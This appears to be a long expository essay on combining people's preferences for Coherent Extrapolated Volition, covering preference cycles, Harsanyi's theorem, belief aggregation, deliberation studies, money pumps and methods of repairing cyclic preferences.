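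We can see what happened by splitting their preferences into two parts. When someone has compared every pair, an option's score is the sum of how strongly she prefers it to each of the others, divided by the number of options. Person 1's total for A is 4 − 1 = 3, so A's score is 1. B's score is 0 and C's is −1. These scores account for preferences of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C, and 2 for A over C. The rest of her preferences form a pure loop, with a strength of 3 each for A over B, B over C, and C over A.

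Person 2 has the same scores but a loop of 3 in the opposite direction. The two disagree about every pair and would tie in every vote, but they agree completely once we remove the loops.

The group's loop sum is the average preference for A over B, plus the average for B over C, plus the average for C over A. Averaging everyone's loop sums always gives the same total.

Unrelated inconsistencies therefore tend to cancel out. Suppose each person's loop sum is equally likely to be 9 or −9, independently of everyone else's. The group's loop sum will typically be about 0.9 above or below zero for a hundred people, and about 0.009 for a million. Suppose everyone also shares a small inconsistency that adds 1 to their loop sum. It would be hard to notice in a group of a hundred, but in a group of a million it would be almost the only inconsistency left.

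A loop sum of 1 would add a third of a point to each of the group's preferences for A over B, B over C, and C over A. If A has the highest score and C the lowest, this would produce a cycle only if their scores are less than a third of a point apart. Small shared loops therefore mostly affect options that are nearly tied. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first.

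The series of fifty pains is less reassuring, because people whose preferences form that cycle strongly prefer the itch to the year of torture. Their inconsistency is therefore not confined to options they find almost equally bad. If most people share the cycle, averaging their preferences will not remove it.

Loop sums also explain how consistent voters can produce a cycle. A vote counts every preference as 1, however strong it is. Someone who ranks the options A, B, C then has a loop sum of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. It would be 0 if her preference for A over C counted as 2, the sum of the other two. All three of Condorcet's voters have a loop sum of 1 in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. A voter whose own preferences form a cycle has a loop sum of 3 or −3.

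### What the numbers assume

Averaging strengths requires us to compare them between people. Dollars are a poor unit for this, because someone who would pay $4 for a swap may just be richer than someone who would pay $2. Suppose we multiply Person 1's numbers by a weight before we average them with Person 2's. The group still ranks the options A, B, C with any weight between one-half and five. It has Person 1's cycle if the weight is above five and Person 2's if it is below one-half. The loop sum is zero only if the weight is 1.

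The ranking is fairly robust in this example, since the weight can vary tenfold without creating a cycle. But if both people's loop sums had been zero, no weights could have created one. The weights can affect which option wins even when people's preferences fit on a scale, but when they don't fit, the weights can also affect whether there is a winner at all.

The rule for averaging loop sums also requires everyone to compare every pair. Most people have seen only a few films, so Jiang and colleagues average each comparison over the people who made it, and the rule no longer holds. Suppose three people each have only one preference. The first prefers A to B, the second prefers B to C, and the third prefers C to A. None of them is inconsistent, but together their preferences form a cycle. Counting the missing preferences as zero would restore the rule, but it would treat them as indifference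 and would not remove the cycle.

If some pairs have never been compared, checking loops of three may not reveal every inconsistency. Jiang and colleagues give an example with six options in which every loop of three sums to zero but a loop through all six does not.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a reason to add up people's utilities instead of combining them in some other way. Suppose that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group prefers one gamble to another whenever everyone does. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' functions:

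u₀ = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ + β

Here u₀ is the group's utility function, the α's are the weights, and β is a constant that does not affect the ranking. The theorem does not determine the weights.

Harsanyi assumed that both the group and its members are consistent, rather than deriving the group's consistency from that of its members. Requiring a group to obey expected utility theory can conflict with many people's ideas of fairness. Suppose you can bring one of two people the juice they like, and the group is indifferent about who gets it. The group must then be indifferent between giving it to the first person and tossing a coin. But many people think the coin toss is fairer, and Arbital recommends something like it in this situation. A group that preferred the coin toss would violate independence, just as people do when they choose A and D in Allais's problem.

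Harsanyi's assumption about individuals is also demanding. People who make Allais's choices don't have the kind of utility function Harsanyi needs, and extrapolation might not give them one, since many of them stand by those choices.

### When preferences have gaps

In 2015 the economists Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon extended Harsanyi's theorem to incomplete preferences. They represented each person's preferences by a set of utility functions, where the person prefers one option to another only when all the functions rank it higher. If the group respects unanimous preferences, then each of the group's utility functions is roughly a weighted sum of utility functions, one from each member.

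For example, suppose the woman torn between medicine and music has two utility functions. Medicine is better by 6 points according to one, and music is better by 6 according to the other. Her husband prefers medicine by 2 points. If we add their utilities with equal weights, either medicine comes out 8 points better or music comes out 4 points better, so the couple is torn as well. If he preferred medicine by 8 points, medicine would come out either 14 or 2 points better, so the couple would prefer it whichever of her utility functions we used.

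Gaps like hers don't cancel the way opposite loops do. If a second person's preference between the same careers also ranged from 6 points in favor of medicine to 6 in favor of music, the average would have the same range. The theorem allows the group to drop some of its utility functions and so become more decisive than its members, but their preferences don't determine which functions it should drop.

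Gaps that come from uncertainty about facts can behave differently. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, imagine two politicians, Ann and Bob, who are considering a reform. The status quo is worth 0 to each of them. There are only two possible futures. In the first, the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, and in the second, these values are swapped. Both politicians think the probability of the first future could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent.

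Ann's expected utility from the reform ranges from −50 to 10, so she has no preference between it and the status quo. Bob has no preference either. But their utilities add up to −40 in both futures, so if we weight them equally, the status quo is better whatever the probability is. The pair has a preference although neither person does, because both are unsure about the same fact and the future that is better for one is worse for the other.

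Kurata and Nakamura use this example to examine a principle that seems to respect people's doubts: if nobody considers one option at least as good as another, the group shouldn't either. Neither Ann nor Bob is confident that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, so the principle would stop the group from preferring the status quo. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, if people's tastes are varied enough, a group that follows this principle has to ignore somebody's tastes unless everyone assigns the same exact probabilities. A group therefore needs to know why its members are withholding judgment before it decides whether to do the same.

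Definite beliefs can also cause trouble. Suppose Ann is convinced that the first future has an 80 per cent chance, and Bob that it has a 20 per cent chance. Each now expects to gain 10 from the reform, so both prefer it, although they will lose 40 between them whichever future occurs. Economists call this spurious unanimity. If a group's members have different beliefs and the group respects all their unanimous preferences, including spurious ones, it can obey expected utility theory only by ignoring some members entirely.

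Preferences are easier to aggregate when each person's beliefs are a range of probabilities. Danan, Gajdos, Tallon and Brian Hill showed in 2016 that everyone's preferences can count as long as at least one set of probabilities falls within everybody's range. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura 2026) shows that this condition becomes much stricter if people consider some probabilities more plausible than others. Everyone's preferences can then count only if there is a set of probabilities that they all consider most plausible, and even people with almost identical views might not have one. In Nakamura's model, people's preferences between uncertain prospects can be intransitive as well as incomplete. The group must still rank outcomes that involve no uncertainty by a weighted sum of people's utilities, but some of the weights may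 have to be zero.

Extrapolation should help with this problem, because people who knew more would disagree less about facts. The procedure could also apply the same probabilities to everyone, just as a helper who knows where the diamond is doesn't rely on Fred's guess. It could instead respect unanimous preferences only when people agree about how good the possible outcomes are. The group then adds up its members' tastes, forms its beliefs separately, and doesn't have to approve a reform that Ann and Bob support for incompatible reasons.

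### The same problem with beliefs

Combining individuals' beliefs into a group's beliefs can also produce an inconsistent result, even when each individual is consistent. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give an example with three experts who estimate a country's future productivity per worker, number of workers, and GDP. GDP must equal productivity per worker multiplied by the number of workers, and each expert's estimates satisfy this.

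| | Productivity (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | 3,016 billion |

The median productivity and number of workers imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. The averages are also inconsistent, since 103,000 times 30 million is 3,090 billion. Averaging preserves consistency when people's preferences fit on a scale, because the preference for A over C is then the sum of the preferences for A over B and B over C, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This rule doesn't extend to products such as GDP, which is productivity times the number of workers.

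Different majorities could accept a moral principle, accept that it implies a ban on eating meat, and oppose the ban. Dietrich and List prove that no rule can avoid such inconsistencies if it treats people equally, works for every combination of consistent judgments, settles each question separately, and meets two other mild conditions. Their theorem applies whenever three or more questions are connected, including yes-or-no questions like these.

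Beliefs have one advantage over preferences because they can be correct. Suppose people judge independently, and each has a less than even chance of guessing too high and a less than even chance of guessing too low. Dietrich and List show that as the group grows, the median answer to each question becomes almost certain to be correct. The correct answers are consistent with each other, so inconsistencies among the medians disappear too. Something similar could happen with moral judgments, but only if people like Sally and Bob are answering the same question and extrapolation tends to lead them to the correct answer.

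Dietrich and List consider independence very unrealistic, because people share evidence and talk to each other. If misleading evidence reaches everyone, the median can stay wrong however large the group is, just as averaging can't remove a loop that everyone shares. People who grew up together, as CEV assumes, would correct some of each other's mistakes but also share more influences.

A group can guarantee consistency by voting on some questions and deriving the answers to the others. The three experts could multiply their median figures for productivity and workers to get a GDP of 2,756 billion euros. But if they derived productivity from their median figures for GDP and workers, they would get about 112,000 euros instead of 106,000. Dietrich and List think this method works best when some questions are clearly more basic than others. It is often unclear which questions about values are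 more basic. A group could vote on general principles and derive its judgments about particular cases, or vote on the cases and look for principles that fit them, and its conclusions might depend on which it did.

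## Should preferences be combined before or after they are extrapolated?

CEV extrapolates people's preferences and then looks for agreement among the results. In *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, Armstrong argues that this may be the wrong order. He imagines a fundamentalist Christian, a strong Marxist, an extreme libertarian and a utilitarian who wants the greatest possible total happiness. We could predict very little from their ideologies about whether they would be kind or rude to a waiter, but more about how they would vote or which charities they would support. Armstrong thinks ideology would matter most if each had complete power over the universe, and that one person's paradise would then almost always be hell for the others.

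Armstrong distinguishes "near mode", how people think about concrete situations in front of them, from "far mode", how they think about distant ideals. People are more alike in near mode. But CEV is based on what they would want if they were more the people they wished they were, and Armstrong expects their answers to come mostly from far mode. Agreement therefore becomes harder the more we extrapolate. Armstrong is no fan of CEV, but he thinks it would work much better if we first combined humanity's present wishes and then extrapolated the combination.

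### Concrete lives and compromises

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the extrapolation would mostly leave far mode out. He compared two ways of correcting a Christian fundamentalist's beliefs. The first is to imagine telling the man that God does not exist, in which case he would scream that we were wrong. The second is to imagine that he expects each action to have the results the AI expects, and see what he would choose. Under the second method, his ideals would matter only as far as they affected his choices in "particular, concrete, lived-in scenarios". When someone asked whether this had always been the plan, Yudkowsky said he hadn't formulated the issue explicitly at the time. He was still unsure how to balance people's stated decisions against their urges.

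This would help if people are wrong about what their ideals would be like in practice. A Marxist who pictured an ordinary Tuesday in his perfect society might find that he would hate living there. But another commenter suggested that people behave alike in daily life because of social pressure, which changes behavior quickly and values only slowly. If the Marxist is polite to his rich neighbor because rudeness has consequences, he might not be polite in a concrete scenario where he had complete power. Someone choosing a future for billions of people also can't imagine living all of their lives. She would need some principle for weighing them, and ideologies differ on what that principle should be.

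A different commenter thought that extrapolation should come first because people are getting better at cooperating. The commenter expected people who knew more to agree on a joint goal instead of trying to conquer their opponents. Someone objected that CEV is an algorithm and does not continue historical trends, although it might use them.

Whether people would compromise depends on how much each minds what the other gets. Suppose two people can each fill half the universe with their own ideal. Each values their own half at 10 and an empty universe at 0. If each values the other's half at −2, splitting the universe is worth 8 to each. If each values it at −12, splitting is worth −2, and both would rather leave the universe empty.

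### How far apart would people end up?

Carlsmith made a case for pessimism in the 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*. A common argument about AI is that a very powerful system with slightly wrong goals would create a world almost worthless to us. Carlsmith pointed out that people's values differ too. If small differences are so dangerous in an AI, it is not obvious why they would be harmless between two people once their values are extrapolated and put into effect.

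How far this argument applies to people depends on how each person's values combine. Suppose two people each care about ten things and have nine of them in common. If the ten things add up, a world that is perfect for one person is 90 per cent as good for the other. But a world might need all ten to be worth anything, just as a world with every pleasure but no variety might seem worthless. In that case, one person's perfect world is worth nothing to the other.

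Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, is more optimistic, although he allows that people might "radically diverge" as they reflect. He argues that dictators do many terrible things because they need to stay in power, and an extrapolated Putin would not have that need. Putin also has friends, people he loves and a sense of beauty that most people would recognize. Habryka's best guess is that the great majority of people, including most of those we call bad, would want to create a world full of flourishing people.

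Habryka considers the objection that some of them would use their power to torture their enemies forever. This would be terrible, but he thinks the good elsewhere would outweigh it unless they also created vast numbers of new victims. Commenters were less sure, and one argued that many people enjoy having power over others for its own sake. A selfish ruler might keep a small circle of people at his mercy and leave the rest of the universe unused, so no flourishing elsewhere would make up for the cruelty. Habryka replied that nearly everyone wants children who will have children of their own, and that this alone would eventually fill the universe. He was more than 90 per cent confident about Putin, while the commenter thought giving Putin control would be worse than extinction.

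Neither side has much evidence, and Habryka suggested a survey to find out whether people would want to keep their false beliefs. He is also comparing each person's ideal world with an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values, which is an easier test to pass than agreement between people. But if he is right, disagreement matters less. Three people with different but good ideals could form Condorcet's pattern, and picking one of those ideals at random would not be a disaster. If Carlsmith's argument applies, however, a random choice could leave two of them with almost nothing they value.

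### When the order changes the result

Suppose three people jointly own land and must decide whether to keep it as forest, farm it or build homes on it. They agree now, but if we extrapolated their preferences separately, each would learn and come to care about different things.

| | Ranking now | Ranking after separate extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Forest, farm, homes | Forest, farm, homes |
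| Person 2 | Forest, farm, homes | Farm, homes, forest |
| Person 3 | Forest, farm, homes | Homes, forest, farm |

If we combine their present rankings, the group puts forest first, then farm, then homes. If we extrapolate first, we get Condorcet's pattern. Combining first therefore avoids a cycle, provided that extrapolating the group's ranking afterwards does not change it.

Extrapolating preferences before combining them can also remove a cycle. Suppose three people want a diamond that is in one of three boxes, and their guesses about where it is lead them to rank the boxes in Condorcet's pattern. Combining their rankings first gives a cycle. If we first tell them that the diamond is in box B, they all want box B.

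The order makes no difference if extrapolation only corrects people's beliefs about how likely various outcomes are, and the group adds up its members' utilities. Ann and Bob's reform was worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob in the first future, and the reverse in the second. If the first future really has a 60 per cent chance, the reform's expected value is −10 for Ann and −30 for Bob, for a total of −40. If we combine their utilities first, the reform is worth −40 in both futures, so its expected value is again −40. This works only because we combined their utilities without their beliefs. If we had combined their votes instead, the result would also have depended on their beliefs, and we couldn't have corrected those from the group's ranking alone.

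### A ranking has no mind

The order matters more when extrapolation changes what people value, and this creates a difficulty for Armstrong's suggestion. Yudkowsky extrapolates Fred's wish to kill Steve by looking at why Fred wants it and what sort of person Fred hopes to become. A combined ranking does not include such reasons or hopes. The three landowners might all put forest first because one likes birds, one likes quiet and one hates the smell of farms. If they learned that the birds had left, only the first would have a reason to reconsider. We would have to go back to the individuals to find out what the group would prefer.

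We could instead invent a person with the group's average values and extrapolate her preferences. But she would need a character as well as values, and the average of several characters may not resemble anyone in the group. If half the group were devout and half were atheists, she might be a lukewarm believer and might respond to arguments about religion differently from either half.

Combining first can also preserve mistakes that most people share. Suppose 95 per cent of a society accepts slavery and 5 per cent opposes it, but nearly everyone would oppose it after hearing the opponents' arguments. If we extrapolate first, the majority could change their minds before their preferences are combined with the minority's. If we combine first, the extrapolation starts from group preferences that favor slavery by 95 to 5. It might still correct the mistake, but it would have to recover the opponents'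 case from those combined preferences.

A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed acting only on what a group's present and extrapolated wishes have in common. The commenter hoped this would reassure people by leaving them some control even if they couldn't tell whether the AI had extrapolated their wishes correctly. This rule would stop an extrapolation from imposing something nobody wants now. But it would do nothing about slavery in this society, because the present and extrapolated wishes conflict. It doesn't always avoid cycles either. The landowners' present and extrapolated majorities both prefer forest to farm and farm to homes, which suggests choosing forest, but the extrapolated majority prefers homes to forest.

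Another suggestion was to give each community its own CEV, so that people with very different ideals would not have to agree. The objection was that this would make the division into communities permanent, even if people later learned something that made them regret it. Each community would also still have to choose whether to combine its members' wishes before or after extrapolating them.

### Extrapolating people together

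CEV already takes a middle course, in which people would grow up together during the extrapolation and the AI would look for agreement afterwards. Yudkowsky wanted growing up together to capture the social forces that make people nicer. The extrapolation could leave out influences that people judged not worth including, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show. He thought that predicting social interaction was probably impossible in practice, but no more so than predicting one person's volition.

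Political scientists have studied a modest version of this. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues describe the hope that discussion moves people toward the attitudes they would hold with unlimited information and reflection, which is close to the aim of extrapolation. They also list fears that discussion makes people's views too similar, pushes them to extremes or lets some participants dominate.

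Discussion could prevent majority cycles without making people agree on the best option, by making their preferences single-peaked. This means that the options can be arranged along a line so that everyone has a favorite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. For example, the three bears have single-peaked preferences about porridge. They disagree about which temperature is best, but they agree that temperature is what matters.

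This rules out cycles because, among any three options on the line (left, middle and right), nobody ranks the middle one last. Someone whose favorite is further left than the middle option prefers middle to right, and someone whose favorite is further right prefers middle to left. So anyone who prefers left to middle also prefers left to right. If a majority prefers left to middle, a majority must also prefer left to right, so there can't be a cycle in which left beats middle, middle beats right and right beats left. The same argument with left and right swapped rules out the reverse cycle. If there are no ties, longer cycles are impossible too, because each would contain a cycle of three. The argument doesn't apply to Condorcet's three voters because each option is somebody's last choice, so none of the options can go in the middle.

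List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether discussion brings preferences closer to this pattern. They used nine deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people meets for a weekend. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with trained moderators and question competing experts. They rank the options before and after. The polls covered thirteen issues, including how to supply electricity in Texas, whether Australia should become a republic, and the future of the airport in New Haven, Connecticut.

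For each issue, List and colleagues found the line that fitted the most participants and measured the share whose rankings were single-peaked along it. The share can't be very low even if people rank options at random. With three options and no ties, some line always fits at least two-thirds of people, and with four options, at least a third.

| How much public attention the issue had received | Issues | Average change in the share who fitted the best line |
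|---|---|---|
| Little | 7 | +14 percentage points |
| Moderate | 3 | +12 points |
| A lot | 3 | −1 point |

The largest rise, from 52 to 80 per cent, was on whether towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue. The options on this issue had a natural order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. The average rise across all thirteen issues was 10 percentage points.

On nine of the thirteen issues, two participants became less likely to have the same favorite. In one Texas poll, 103 of the 149 people with a clear favorite initially preferred building wind or solar facilities. After the weekend, 65 of 224 did, and 115 preferred saving energy. The chance that two people had the same favorite fell from 52 to 37 per cent, while the share of people whose preferences fitted a line rose from 41 to 56 per cent.

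Learning seems to have helped participants' preferences fit a line. The share whose preferences did so rose by an average of 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and 5 points among those who knew less. On the three widely discussed issues, it rose by 8 points among the better informed and fell by 11 among the rest. In the Australian poll, the less informed seem to have moved away from one way of arranging the options without all settling on another.

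These results are encouraging for CEV, but they don't show that discussion removed any cycles. Even before the discussion, each of the thirteen issues had an option that no majority ranked below another. The weekend changed which option that was on eight issues. A group that is almost single-peaked can also have a cycle. Suppose 50 people rank three options left, middle, right, another 50 rank them middle, right, left, and one person ranks them right, left, middle. All but one of the 101 people fit the left-to-right line, but majorities prefer left to middle by 51 to 50, middle to right by 100 to 1, and right to left by 51 to 50. Such cases need a close balance between groups, and in simulations by List and colleagues, cycles became less likely as more people fitted a line.

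It may also be harder to arrange the options that extrapolated people would consider along a single line. Options for tax revenue can be ordered from local control to compulsory sharing, but people deciding the future of humanity would care about freedom, equality, pleasure, knowledge and much else. If two of these values order the options differently, people's preferences could fail to fit one line even if everyone understood the options perfectly.

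### When discussion creates a cycle

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, ran computer simulations of people changing their preferences in response to each other's. They found that discussion tends to create inconsistent group preferences when participants are strongly biased toward their own opinions.

Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, explains how the model works. Participants announce their rankings one at a time in random order. After each announcement, every listener adopts a ranking somewhere between her own and the speaker's, which may mean keeping her own. She chooses the one that makes this quantity smallest:

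√(b × d(own, new)² + (1 − b) × d(announced, new)²)

Here b is her bias, from 0 to 1, and d is the distance between two rankings. One way to measure this distance is to count the pairs of options that the rankings order differently.

A strong bias can cause trouble. Suppose, for example, that three people each have a bias of 0.8 and never rank two options as tied.

| | Before person 2 speaks | One possible result afterwards |
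|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Person 2 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| Person 3 | A, C, B | C, A, B |

At first, the majority ranks the options A, B, C. Person 2 then announces the ranking B, C, A, which differs from person 3's ranking on all three pairs. For person 3, the quantity under the square root is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 if she keeps her ranking and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 if she changes one pair. Larger changes are worse, so she changes one pair. She can move to either A, B, C or C, A, B, and the second would give the group Condorcet's cycle.

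Nobody will then change her mind again, however long they talk. Each person disagrees with each of the others about two pairs, so keeping her ranking gives 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and changing one pair gives 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. They respond to someone whose ranking is the complete opposite of their own, but not to anyone closer. With a bias of 0.6, person 1 would also have moved when person 2 spoke, to the ranking B, A, C. B would then have beaten both other options, whichever way person 3 had moved.

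Rafiee Rad and Roy also found a helpful effect in groups whose members can be indifferent between options. In their simulations, discussion tended to move these groups closer to single-plateaued preferences. A person with such preferences can have several equally good favorites next to each other on the line, and she likes options less the farther they are from those favorites on either side. This pattern reliably prevents cycles in these groups, while single-peaked preferences do not. Both effects occurred whether or not participants came to see the issue in the same terms.

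Sahrani objects that the model's participants have no view of what the issue is about and just copy parts of each other's rankings. In his own model, participants also discuss where each candidate stands on various policies, which can reduce cycles. He compared an earlier version of the model with data from America in One Room, an experiment in political deliberation. It fitted people's changes of opinion better when participants' trust in each other depended on what he calls ego than when it depended on knowledge. If people influence each other this way, those who grow up together may not learn the most from the best-informed people among them.

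The order of speakers can also matter. If person 3 had spoken first in the example, person 2 would have been the one to move, and at that point A would still have beaten both other options. Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy studied anchoring, in which an early contribution has too much influence on a discussion, and found that it often accompanies movement toward single-plateaued preferences. A group's preferences could therefore become easier to combine partly because of who happened to speak first. The same kind of path dependence can affect one person hearing arguments.

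If a group's preferences form a cycle, more mutual influence may not remove it. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) models agents who keep updating on each other's views, some with more influence than others. The agents can all settle on an option that beats every other in pairwise comparisons weighted by influence. If those comparisons form a cycle, no option attracts the whole group.

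An extrapolation could improve on a real discussion by running the same conversation with different speakers going first, and by making people less stubborn if they wished they were. But one person may wish she were more open-minded while her neighbor is proud of standing firm. If the extrapolation respects both preferences, the views they end up sharing will mostly be her neighbor's, because she will change her mind more.

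## Should coherence be imposed by repairing the result?

If someone's extrapolated preferences still contain a cycle, we could repair them by changing them until they form a consistent ranking. The case for this depends on how much harm the cycle does and whether there is one right repair. If there isn't, whoever picks the method is partly picking the person's preferences.

### What a cycle costs

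A cycle gives no guidance about what to choose. Whichever of the three toppings the pizza eater picks, they like another one better, so the rule "never take an option when a better one is available" forbids all three. A looser rule could permit all three, but it wouldn't help the eater choose between them.

Cyclic preferences can also cost even a careful person money. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes an academic in 1955 whose dean has three contracts on his desk.

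| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

She prefers A to B and B to C, because the more senior post is worth giving up $500 for. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot of money. She starts with contract A. Like the trader with the pizza eater, the dean can charge her $20 for each swap and take her from A to C to B and back to A, leaving her $60 poorer.

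She could avoid this if she knew what the dean was planning. She would realize that if she swapped C for B, she would then pay to get A back, leaving her with A and a total bill of $60. She would rather keep C, so she would pay $20 for it and stop. This is fine by her own standards because she prefers C to A.

However, Gustafsson describes another series of offers that works even if she knows all of them in advance. With the dean's contracts, it could go like this.

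1. She can pay $20 to keep A, which ends the negotiation.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B free of charge, which also ends it.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C free of charge or keep A.

At the third offer she would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between getting B and paying $20 to keep A. If she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. Each decision makes sense given what she expects to do later, so Gustafsson blames her preferences.

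Nobody is likely to sell contracts to an extrapolated humanity, so the lack of guidance is probably the more serious problem for CEV. But a cycle could waste resources even without someone like the dean to exploit it. If a group prefers a forest to a farm, a farm to homes, and homes to a forest, someone acting on its preferences one step at a time could clear a forest for homes, demolish the homes for a farm, and replant the forest.

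### Gaps are less dangerous than cycles

Writers on AI safety have often claimed more than this. They cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that anyone whose preferences don't fit a utility function can end up with less than they could certainly have had. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no such theorems exist. The best-known candidate, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, proves that preferences fit a utility function over gambles if and only if they satisfy four axioms. It isn't about losses. Another candidate, the complete class theorem, is about strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

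One commenter responded with a short proof that someone who can't be money-pumped must have transitive preferences. The proof assumes that the person can put a price on every swap, so their preferences can't have gaps. Thornley accepted that this was a theorem, but said it ruled out only cycles and didn't show that the person must have a utility function.

Much of the dispute is therefore about incompleteness. Suppose the woman torn between medicine and music has a medical job. Someone offers to swap it for a job in music, and then to swap that for her old medical job with $1,000 less pay. She has no preference in either swap, so she might accept both and end up with a worse version of the job she started with.

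But she doesn't have to accept, and Thornley pointed out that she can protect herself by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up medicine at full pay, she refuses medicine at lower pay and stays in music. If her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers, this rule protects her from every money pump that relies on gaps, and it never makes her act against a preference.

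Gustafsson thinks that rationality requires completeness, and he rejects rules of this kind. He holds that the rational choice depends only on the options still available. On this view, once she has given up the medical job at full pay, its loss is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect her next choice. Using this assumption and some others, he constructs a money pump that makes someone with a gap in their preferences pay. In her case, the pump consists of four offers.

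1. Pay $100 to keep the medical job, which ends the negotiation.
2. If not, pay $200 to keep it, which also ends the negotiation.
3. If not, take the job in music for free, which ends it too.
4. If not, choose between keeping the medical job for free and taking the job in music for a $100 fee.

At the fourth offer she is torn and might choose either option. So at the third she takes music for free, because refusing might leave her paying for it and could not get her anything she prefers. The second offer is then a choice between music and medicine with a $200 fee, and she is again torn and might choose either. At the first offer, refusing might cost her $200 instead of $100 and would not lead to anything she prefers to medicine with a $100 fee. She therefore pays $100 for a job that she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

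Thornley's rule breaks this chain. If she refuses to pay $100, she knows she won't later pay $200, so she has no reason to pay at the start. The disagreement is about whether a past offer may influence her. It is hard to see why it shouldn't, since the rule costs her nothing and saves her $100. One commenter objected that someone who follows such a rule behaves as if she had complete preferences, with her memory filling in the gaps. That may be so, but she fills them as she makes her own choices, so nobody has to fill them for her in advance.

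The rule can't protect the professor, because once she has turned down all but one of the contracts, the last one is always worse than one she rejected. The argument for repair is therefore much stronger for cycles than for gaps. It is also weaker than it might look for the other axioms of expected utility theory, such as independence, because Gustafsson's money pumps for those axioms assume complete preferences.

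### Two ways to repair a cycle

We can compare repairs by applying them to Person 2 from the example about adding up strengths. He prefers B to A by $2, C to B by $2, and A to C by $5.

One method is to reverse the preferences as little as possible. The mathematician John Kemeny proposed this in 1959 for combining several people's rankings. His rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest of their preferences between pairs. For one person with preferences of different strengths, we can choose the ranking that minimizes the total strength of the preferences it contradicts.

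| Ranking | Preferences it reverses | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | B over A | $2 |
| B, A, C | C over B | $2 |
| A, B, C | B over A, C over B | $4 |
| C, B, A | A over C | $5 |
| B, C, A | C over B, A over C | $7 |
| C, A, B | B over A, A over C | $7 |

The rankings A, C, B and B, A, C are tied for first place, although B is the worst option in one and the best in the other. Three options have only six possible rankings to check, but twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Shortcuts often make the search faster, but no known method is quick in every case.

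The other method is to give each option a score so that the differences between scores are as close as possible to the strengths of his preferences. We do this by least squares, which means choosing the scores that minimize the sum of the squared errors. When someone has compared every pair, these are the scores we calculated earlier by dividing each option's total by the number of options.

Person 2's scores are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C, so the ranking is A, B, C. Each preference these scores imply is $3 away from what he told us, so the squared errors add up to 27. This is a poor fit, because treating all three options as equally good would give a total of 33, which is not much worse.

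The least-squares ranking reverses both of Person 2's $2 preferences, although reversing either would have been enough to remove the cycle. It does so because it fits all three strengths together as closely as possible, whereas the first method keeps some preferences intact and discards others completely. Neither approach is a mistake, because he has told us how strongly he prefers each option to each other option, but not which kind of error he would mind more.

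A third possibility is to treat the options in a cycle as tied. Stuart Armstrong did this in *Toy model piece 1: partial preferences revisited*, part of a project on turning people's preferences into utility functions, though he later replaced the method. Treating the options as tied would make A, B and C equally good for Person 2, even though his preference for A over C is by far his strongest. For the person with the fifty pains, it would make a year of torture as good as an itch.

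The first two methods produce three rankings, which all put A above C and differ only in where they place B. We could therefore keep the preference for A over C and leave B unranked against both. This removes the cycle without adding anything he didn't tell us, and it leaves him with a gap, which Thornley's rule can handle. But he would then have no preference in some choices where he used to have one.

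### Three identical plates

Even A's place above C depends on how we list the options. Suppose B is a meal that Person 2 could have on any of three plates, and he doesn't care which. If we count the meal on each plate as a separate option, there are five options. C's score becomes 0.2, each version of B gets 0, and A gets −0.2. The ranking is now C, B, A, the reverse of what it was before.

Reversing as little as possible now also gives C, B, A. Reversing his preference for A over C still costs $5. But he now has six preferences worth $2 each, three for a version of B over A and three for C over a version of B. Keeping A above C would mean reversing at least three of these six, which would cost at least $6.

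A reader found a similar problem with Armstrong's *Toy model piece 1* by imagining someone who ranks four possible worlds in one list and three in another, but has never compared worlds across the lists. The method spaces the worlds in each list evenly around zero, so the best world in the longer list scores 3 and the best in the shorter list scores 2. If we add two copies of the shorter list's worst world, each differing by the position of one atom and each very slightly worse, the best world in that list rises to 4. Armstrong replied that the tiny preferences among the copies belonged in a separate list with a very low weight. This would fix the example, but someone has to decide which differences are tiny.

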